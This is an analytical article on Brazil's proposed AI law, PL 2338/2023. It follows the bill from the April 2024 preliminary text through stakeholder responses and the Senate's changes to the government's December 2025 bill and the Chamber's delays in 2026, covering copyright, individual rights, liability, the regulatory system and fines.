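Article 38 required all AI agents, whatever their system's risk class, to report serious security incidents to the competent authority. These included risks to life and physical safety, interruptions to critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The authority would set the reporting deadline and could order the agent to reverse or limit the harm.

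The list also included the spread of disinformation and of speech that promotes hatred or violence, but did not make clear how serious the spread had to be. A company whose chatbot repeated a false rumour to a few users could not have known from the law whether it had to report this.

### Copyright

The copyright rules came after Article 49, in the chapter on promoting innovation. Under Article 53, a supplier that had used protected works to develop a system had to disclose which works it had used. "Supplier" was a strange choice, because the developer is the one who knows what went into the training data.

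Article 54 allowed research and educational institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to mine protected works for AI development without infringing copyright. They needed lawful access and a non-commercial purpose, could use no more than was necessary, and could not compete with the normal exploitation of the works. Institutions controlled by a for-profit AI company could not rely on the exception.

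In other cases, Article 55 let rights holders prohibit the use of their works. (Its cross-reference is garbled, but must mean Article 54.) The law firm KLA Advogados' summary, *Senate Commission Presents Substitute For Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), describes this as an option for authors to restrict use. The text did not specify what would happen if an author had not objected. If silence meant consent, a novelist would have had to find out about each model and object in time. Otherwise, a commercial developer would have needed permission for every book.

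Article 57 provided for paying rights holders when commercial systems used their works, but left the details to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new rules. The amount would depend on how much the developer had used the works and how far the system competed with them. Article 56 prohibited retaliation. For example, a search company could not have demoted a newspaper in its results for refusing to let the company train AI on the newspaper's articles. Article 58 left the legal protection of AI-generated works to a sector regulator.

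### The rights of affected people

Article 8 gave everyone affected by an AI system four rights: to know in advance that they were interacting with one, to privacy and data protection, to human participation in its decisions, and to non-discrimination and the correction of bias. The right to human participation depended on the context and the state of the technology. People could enforce their rights individually or collectively, before a regulator or in court.

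If a system had "relevant legal effects", meaning that it affected constitutional rights and freedoms, Article 9 also gave affected people the right to an explanation, to contest the system's decisions or predictions, and to human oversight. Explanations had to be free, in plain language, and provided within a reasonable time, which could be longer for complex systems.

Article 11 required this oversight to be meaningful when a high-risk system profiled people's behaviour, might cause effects that were hard to reverse, or endangered life or physical safety. If human review was demonstrably impossible, the agent instead had to find another effective way to reconsider the decision, take the person's arguments into account and repair any damage. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the agent had to prove the impossibility, and that cost alone would not have been enough.

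The associations in Fórum Empresarial objected that the new rights would cover every system with some layer of AI. They predicted mass litigation in which judges would assess systems that sector regulators understood better. They were right that the basic rights would apply this broadly, but a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI is not much of a burden. Their objection to the stronger rights in Article 9 is more convincing, because the constitutional articles underlying "relevant legal effects" cover so much of life that companies would have struggled to tell when those rights applied.

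Idec criticised the same uncertainty but wanted all the rights, including explanation and contestation, to apply to every system. That would have been clearer, but it would also have entitled people to contest a music recommendation. Idec's proposal to restore a fuller right to information was better. Before using a system, people would have learned what it was for, who operated it and what categories of personal data it used. Under Article 8, they would have learned little more than that it was automated.

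### What a refused borrower could ask for

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after its credit-scoring model gives her a low score. If she applied through an app, the bank should have told her in advance that she was dealing with AI. If a clerk took her application and looked up the score out of her sight, the bank could have argued that she never interacted with the system.

To demand an explanation, she would have had to show relevant legal effects. The Constitution's list of fundamental rights does not mention credit, but it does include equality, consumer protection and housing, so she would have had a good case, especially if the loan was for a home. She could then have asked the bank for:

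- the logic of the system and the expected consequences of the decision for her;
- how much the score had contributed to the refusal;
- the data it had used and their sources, the criteria and, where appropriate, their weights in her case;
- how to contest the decision;
- how much human supervision there had been, and how to ask for a person to intervene.

A good answer might have been that the score decided the outcome, that two late card payments and her postcode had lowered it most, and that an employee could review it. The bank could have withheld trade secrets but would still have had to give her "sufficient and intelligible" information. The text did not settle what should happen if the bank called its criteria secret. Idec sensibly proposed letting companies keep their code secret, but not the basic criteria for a decision.

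She could also have contested the score, which is a prediction about repayment. If the model was high-risk, its use of behavioural profiles required meaningful human oversight, so an employee who could only read the score back to her would not have been enough. The bank could hardly have claimed that human review was impossible, since people assessed loans long before computers did. It would have owed her a proper reconsideration, but not the loan itself.

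A bank using a high-risk model to assess applicants would also have needed a governance officer, technical documentation, logs, reliability tests and an impact assessment. A rejected applicant could have read the published conclusions of that assessment, but Article 9 did not entitle her to the logs or test results. Instituto Alana wanted the explanation given to applicants to include the methods and tests used to correct bias, and wanted people to be able to obtain technical documentation for use in court. This would have helped, because an applicant cannot tell from her own refusal whether the model treats her whole neighbourhood worse.

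### The reduced rule on discrimination

The postcode is also a good test of Idec's complaint that Gomes had replaced the original bill's article on discrimination with one "timid" line. The old article prohibited the implementation and use of systems that could cause direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination. It expressly covered the use of sensitive personal data and apparently neutral criteria that disadvantaged a group. It allowed groups to be treated differently only for demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate reasons. The preliminary text instead gave people a right to non-discrimination and to the correction of bias.

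Idec overstated what was lost with the deleted article. Gomes kept non-discrimination as a general principle and added duties to reduce bias, particularly for high-risk systems. Idec also said duties of transparency, explainability and auditing followed from the article, but the wording it asked Gomes to restore does not mention them.

Its main point is nevertheless right. Under the old article, a bank that used postcodes would have had to show a legitimate reason for the disadvantage to non-white neighbourhoods, or stop using the system. Under the new text, an applicant could demand that the bank correct the bias, but her case would first have had to meet the definition of indirect discrimination. That definition excluded any criterion that was not "abusive and unlawful", which is close to circular because whether discrimination is unlawful then depends on whether the criterion is unlawful.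 Idec proposed extending the definition to protect individuals as well as groups, but kept this exclusion.

### Who would pay for harm

Article 32 required a supplier or operator whose AI system caused damage to repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. The rules on fault depended on the risk class:

| System | What the injured person had to show | How the company could defend itself |
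|---|---|---|
| High or excessive risk | Damage that the system caused, but no fault | Only with the exemptions in Article 33 |
| All others | Damage that the system caused; the law presumed fault | By proving that it was not at fault, or with the same exemptions |

Under Article 33, AI agents would not be liable if they proved that they had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. They would also not be liable if the damage was entirely due to the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event. Article 34 would keep consumer cases under the Consumer Defence Code, which imposes strict liability.

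Idec wanted liability without fault for every system. It argued that AI is too opaque for victims to work out what went wrong, and that companies would monitor quality less carefully if they could avoid liability by disproving fault. But under Article 32 the company, not the victim, had to produce evidence about fault, so a company that could not explain its own system would often have lost. Stricter consumer rules already covered most ordinary customers. Idec's proposal would mainly have helped people harmed by lower-risk systems outside consumer relationships, such as a business that lost a contract because of a translation error.

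The objection is much stronger for public bodies. Idec pointed out that Article 37 of the Constitution makes the state, and private companies that provide public services, liable without fault. An ordinary law cannot reduce this standard to presumed fault, so Article 32 should at least have made an exception for these bodies and companies.

Idec also asked for joint liability, which would probably have made more difference. For high-risk systems, Gomes's text would have made each company liable without fault, but only in proportion to its part in the damage. A job applicant harmed by a hiring tool might have had to establish how much of the damage the reseller and the employer had each caused, and perhaps sue both. With joint liability, she could have claimed the full amount from either company, and the two would have had to divide the cost between themselves.

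Fórum Empresarial opposed the new liability regime altogether. It argued that the Civil Code and consumer law already provide for liability without fault where appropriate, and that more of it would discourage investment or raise prices. But the more existing law already covers, the weaker the second argument becomes, because Article 32 would have added less. Under the Civil Code, a court has to decide whether an activity is risky enough for liability without fault, so Article 32 would still have changed the law by settling this in advance for all high-risk systems. The associations preferred minimum governance standards that would define reasonable care for companies and judges. Such standards would have been useful for lower-risk systems, where a company could defend itself by proving that it had taken care.

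## Who would enforce the rules, and how the proposal was received

Articles 40 to 44 of the preliminary text joined existing regulators in a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) rather than creating a single AI regulator. One federal body, the competent authority, would coordinate the system.

### The members of the SIA and their powers

Article 40, in the copy that Instituto Alana reproduced, gave the SIA four kinds of member:

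- the competent authority, which the executive would choose;
- state regulators, including those for particular sectors, the competition authority (Cade) and "state regulators of AI", a category that the text left unexplained;
- self-regulatory bodies that companies set up;
- accredited certifiers.

The competent authority would represent Brazil in international bodies on AI. Together with the other regulators, it would write binding general rules on how people exercise their rights, what organisations must publish about their use of AI, the certification of high-risk systems, impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents. For everything else it could issue only non-binding guidelines.

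Sector regulators kept their powers over their own industries. When a regulator drafted AI rules, the competent authority had to give an opinion, which the regulator could ignore. Under Article 42, a federal mediation and conciliation chamber would resolve disputes between the competent authority and other members of the SIA. The article did not mention disputes between two sector regulators, for example over an insurance product that a bank sells.

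Many uses of AI, such as hiring by supermarkets, have no sector regulator equivalent to the Central Bank, which supervises lending. Article 41 gave the competent authority full power to make rules and impose penalties in such cases, but only for "economic activities", so a town council using AI to allocate nursery places arguably fell outside it. The article also seems to have excluded any activity with an accredited self-regulatory body. Read literally, it could have let an industry without a regulator escape the authority's full control by founding such a body.

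Under Article 43, the authority could investigate by auditing systems, ordering a company to pay for an independent audit, accepting anonymous reports and giving accredited researchers access to data. It could also settle cases by agreement. The refused borrower could have petitioned the authority, but only after showing that she had complained to the bank and it had not resolved the matter in time.

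### Gomes's reasons and the ANPD

Gomes defended this hybrid design at the April session. He said nobody was better placed than the Central Bank to regulate AI in finance, and made the same argument for the health and telecommunications regulators. But AI also crosses sectors, including unregulated ones, so he thought someone had to coordinate. He did not want to "reinvent the wheel" or give anyone a monopoly on regulating AI. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he also thanked associations of banks, health insurers, retailers and technology companies for persuading him on this point. The design was therefore partly a concession to industries that preferred their existing regulators.

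The executive had asked for the coordinating role to go to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. Gomes said he looked favourably on the request, provided that the government "reconfigured and strengthened" the ANPD, but he wanted to debate it further. His main argument was that Brazil was not in a position to create a new body, and he cited the Netherlands as a country that had used an existing one.

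In *PL 2338* (2024), its May comments on the preliminary text, the ANPD agreed, describing itself as the most suitable body to lead the system because of its technical experience and its duty to protect personal data. It also asked for stronger guarantees of independence. Gomes had defined the competent authority as a body with technical, decision-making and financial autonomy. The ANPD wanted the law to add that no ministry could direct the authority and that its directors would serve fixed terms. This was reasonable because the authority would also have to regulate the government's own use of AI.

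The ANPD also proposed replacing the three overlapping definitions of foundation models, general-purpose systems and generative AI with one definition of general-purpose AI, since a law tied to current techniques would soon become outdated. It wanted to drop the rule that stopped public bodies' biometric systems from processing data on race, and to prohibit only unlawful or abusive discrimination based on such data. That would have made it easier to test facial recognition for racial bias.

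### Certification, self-regulation, sandboxes and workers

Article 36 let the authority accredit associations of AI companies, technical users and specialists to certify systems or firms. Gomes described this certification as a "safe AI" seal. Article 37 let companies form non-profit bodies to set technical standards and work out how the law's governance duties applied in their field. The authority could suspend these bodies' rules on high-risk AI, and had to set requirements to prevent conflicts of interest. Article 36 included no such safeguard for certifiers, although an association that certifies its own members has an obvious conflict.

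Articles 46 to 48 allowed regulators to authorise sandboxes, in which a company tries out an AI system under supervision for a limited time. Participants would remain liable for any harm to others. ITS Rio supported sandboxes but wanted regulators to be required to run them, as in the European AI Act, with priority access for small firms and start-ups. This was sensible, because a regulator with a small budget could have chosen not to run any.

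Article 49 required the SIA, together with the Ministry of Labour, to publish principles and best practices on work. These were meant to reduce job losses, improve health and safety, and support collective bargaining. The article gave workers no enforceable rights. ITS Rio called employment "almost absent" from the bill and asked for retraining programmes and changes to the school curriculum.

### Sanctions

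Article 45 offered six penalties:

1. a warning;
2. a fine;
3. publication of the infraction;
4. exclusion from sandboxes for up to five years;
5. partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, temporarily or for good;
6. a ban on processing particular databases.

The authority had to consider the harm, the company's good faith, its finances, any earlier infractions and its efforts to reduce risk. Following a voluntary code of conduct could count as a sign of good faith. In urgent cases, the authority could act before the proceedings ended, including by imposing fines to force compliance.

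For a private company, the fine could reach 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes, but never more than R$50 million per infraction. The cap took effect once revenue passed R$2.5 billion:

| Group's revenue in Brazil | 2% of revenue | Highest fine per infraction |
|---|---|---|
| R$100 million | R$2 million | R$2 million |
| R$1 billion | R$20 million | R$20 million |
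| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million |
| R$5 billion | R$100 million | R$50 million |
| R$50 billion | R$1 billion | R$50 million |

The cap therefore favoured the largest companies. A group with revenue of R$50 billion risked only 0.1 per cent of that revenue. A foreign developer that earned little in Brazil also risked only a small fine, however large its worldwide revenue. The total a company could be fined depended heavily on what counted as one infraction, which Article 45 did not define. If a biased model rejected 10,000 applicants, the authority might have counted one infraction or thousands.

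Suspension was the more serious threat for such companies. Anyone who developed, supplied or used a prohibited system would receive at least a fine, and a company would also face suspension of "its activities". Taken literally, that meant suspending the company's business, not just the system, a drastic penalty for a large firm with one unlawful product.

The text was also unclear about who would impose these penalties. Article 45 let the competent authority impose them, but Article 41 gave that authority full sanctioning power only where no sector regulator existed. A bank could have argued that only the Central Bank had the power to fine it.

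### How business responded

On 3 May, 24 business associations wrote through Fórum Empresarial. They welcomed certification, self-regulation, sandboxes, the larger role for sector regulators and the more flexible approach to high-risk systems. They objected to the central authority, the new sanctions and rights, the liability rules and the amount of governance work.

They wanted the SIA to be a council in which no regulator outranked another, and asked Gomes to delete the articles on the competent authority's powers. They feared conflicts over jurisdiction, and pointed out that data protection law already gave the ANPD the leading role on personal data. The uncertainty over who could fine a bank supports their concern about jurisdiction. But a council without a lead regulator would have left a supermarket's hiring software unregulated, except where personal data or consumer law applied. Clarifying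 the division of powers would have been better than removing the coordinator.

The associations also argued that new sanctions would punish companies twice for the same conduct, since consumer and data protection laws already had penalties. Article 45 allowed penalties under several laws, but it required the authority to take into account any final penalty for the same act. This requirement reduced the risk of excessive punishment but did not rule it out.

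Their request for more time was reasonable, because the text had grown from about 40 articles to about 70 and many of the additions had not yet been debated. The committee still hoped to vote in May so that the president could sign the law during the G20 summit in November.

### How consumer groups and researchers responded

Idec, the consumer association, welcomed the new provisions on sustainable innovation, workers, copyright and training, but its overall judgement was negative. It thought the text protected consumers less than Pacheco's bill did, especially on surveillance and discrimination, and that public participation was a formality, limited to consultations and hearings with no duty to respond to comments.

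Idec also complained that the text postponed the rules on high-risk systems without naming the authority responsible. It said this left gaps, increased the risk of conflicts with other laws and made the future regulator's powers hard to understand. The last point is exaggerated, because Articles 41 and 43 described those powers at length. But the omission mattered, because a regulator with experienced staff and independent directors would enforce the same articles very differently from an office inside a ministry. Idec acknowledged that Congress had limited power to choose the authority. Under the Brazilian Constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies, which probably explains why Gomes left the choice to the executive.

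The digital rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede said more about facial recognition, autonomous weapons and the missing list of high-risk uses than about the regulator. It said the text, though presented as risk-based, ignored violations that marginalised Brazilians already suffered. Gomes had thanked the coalition and the National Confederation of Industry for persuading him to add a chapter on promoting innovation.

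ITS Rio was much less impressed by that chapter, writing that the text was "practically silent" on ways to promote innovation and left that to the executive. It wanted to rebuild the whole bill around competition, risk control and innovation, and warned that large technology companies could restrict competitors' access to essential resources. The criticism was largely justified, because Gomes had made the competition authority a member of the SIA but had given it no new powers over AI markets.

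The institute also cited a ruling by the Federal Court of Accounts, which had warned that the two main AI bills could endanger innovation. The committee received that ruling on the day Gomes presented his text, so the court cannot have been judging his version. ITS Rio also complained that the Senate had collected many contributions but, unlike the Central Bank in its own consultations, had never formally explained which ones it accepted and why.

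### What the Senate changed in 2024

The committee missed its target of voting in May. Gomes presented his formal report in June, revised it in July and kept amending it afterwards. His *Complementação de Voto* is one of several supplementary reports. The committee approved the bill on 5 December and the full Senate passed it on 10 December, after the G20 summit.

Business was still seeking a seat in the SIA during the later debate. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed adding three representatives of employers' confederations, according to a Senado Federal report on amendments. Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to remove the copyright rules from the bill, arguing that copyright was too complex for a general law on AI, but the Senate kept them.

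The text that the Senate passed retained the basic design of prohibited uses, high-risk systems and a network of regulators, but it changed several of the April provisions:

- **Authority:** it named the ANPD as coordinator of the SIA.
- **Risk classes:** it included a list of high-risk uses, which regulators could extend, and prohibited autonomous weapons. It dropped the recommendation of online content. Exceptions for live facial recognition by the police remained.
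- **Duties:** the preliminary assessment became optional for most systems, though not for general-purpose and generative AI. High-risk systems still needed an algorithmic impact assessment.
- **Liability and fines:** the Civil Code and consumer law would govern most claims for damage, much as the business associations had wanted. The ceiling on fines stayed the same.

Civil society got back the fixed list, while companies avoided the new liability rules and much of the compulsory self-assessment. The two changes to classification are fairly compatible, because a company can check a list without a long assessment. But a company that skips the assessment has no record of why it considered its system low-risk, which makes a mistaken or dishonest classification harder to prove.

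FIEMG (2025), a study for businesses by the Minas Gerais industry federation, treated the 10 December text as the latest version but warned that it could still change before becoming law.

### The government's bill of December 2025

The Senate's choice of the ANPD raised the constitutional problem again, because a senator's bill would give new duties to a federal executive body. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, explained that the government introduced a separate bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025, to avoid this problem. The new bill reached the Chamber of Deputies on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*.

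Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, reproduced the government's text for the Brazilian Bar Institute. It settles several points that the April text had left open:

| Question | Preliminary text, April 2024 | Government's bill, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates the regulators? | A federal body that the executive would name | The ANPD, under policies set by a new council |
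| Who covers activities without a sector regulator? | The competent authority, for economic activities, apparently unless an accredited self-regulatory body existed | The ANPD, for economic and social activities |
| Who penalises companies in regulated sectors? | Unclear | The sector regulator |
| What role do companies have? | Membership through self-regulatory bodies and certifiers | Seats on an advisory committee, alongside civil society |

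By then the ANPD had become a regulatory agency, which partly met Gomes's condition that the government strengthen it. But the new council would consist of the heads of the ANPD and up to five ministries. It would approve the strategic guidelines that the ANPD and the sector regulators had to carry out, and could require them to consider changes to the high-risk list. The ANPD would still write binding rules without needing the council's consent for each one. Even so, the ANPD would have less independence than it had asked for in 2024, particularly when investigating one of those ministries.

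Each regulator could add high-risk uses in its own field after analysing the likely effects and hearing from the companies and people concerned. The April text had thirteen criteria for this, and the government's bill has seven. The new list includes harm to children's development, which Instituto Alana had wanted regulators to take more seriously, but omits the system's benefits. Small firms and start-ups would get priority access to sandboxes, as ITS Rio had proposed. The competition authority could order developers of high-risk AI to open their training data when investigating specific signs of anti-competitive conduct.

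### The position in the Chamber

PL 2338/2023 also needs the approval of the Chamber of Deputies, where Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur. On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, and Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* added that Ribeiro was still drafting his report. Motta had a practical reason to seek agreement, because the bill began in the Senate and any changes the Chamber makes must go back there for a final decision.

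PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the rapporteur on 25 August, during the election campaign. The Chamber is not known to have voted between then and early December 2026.
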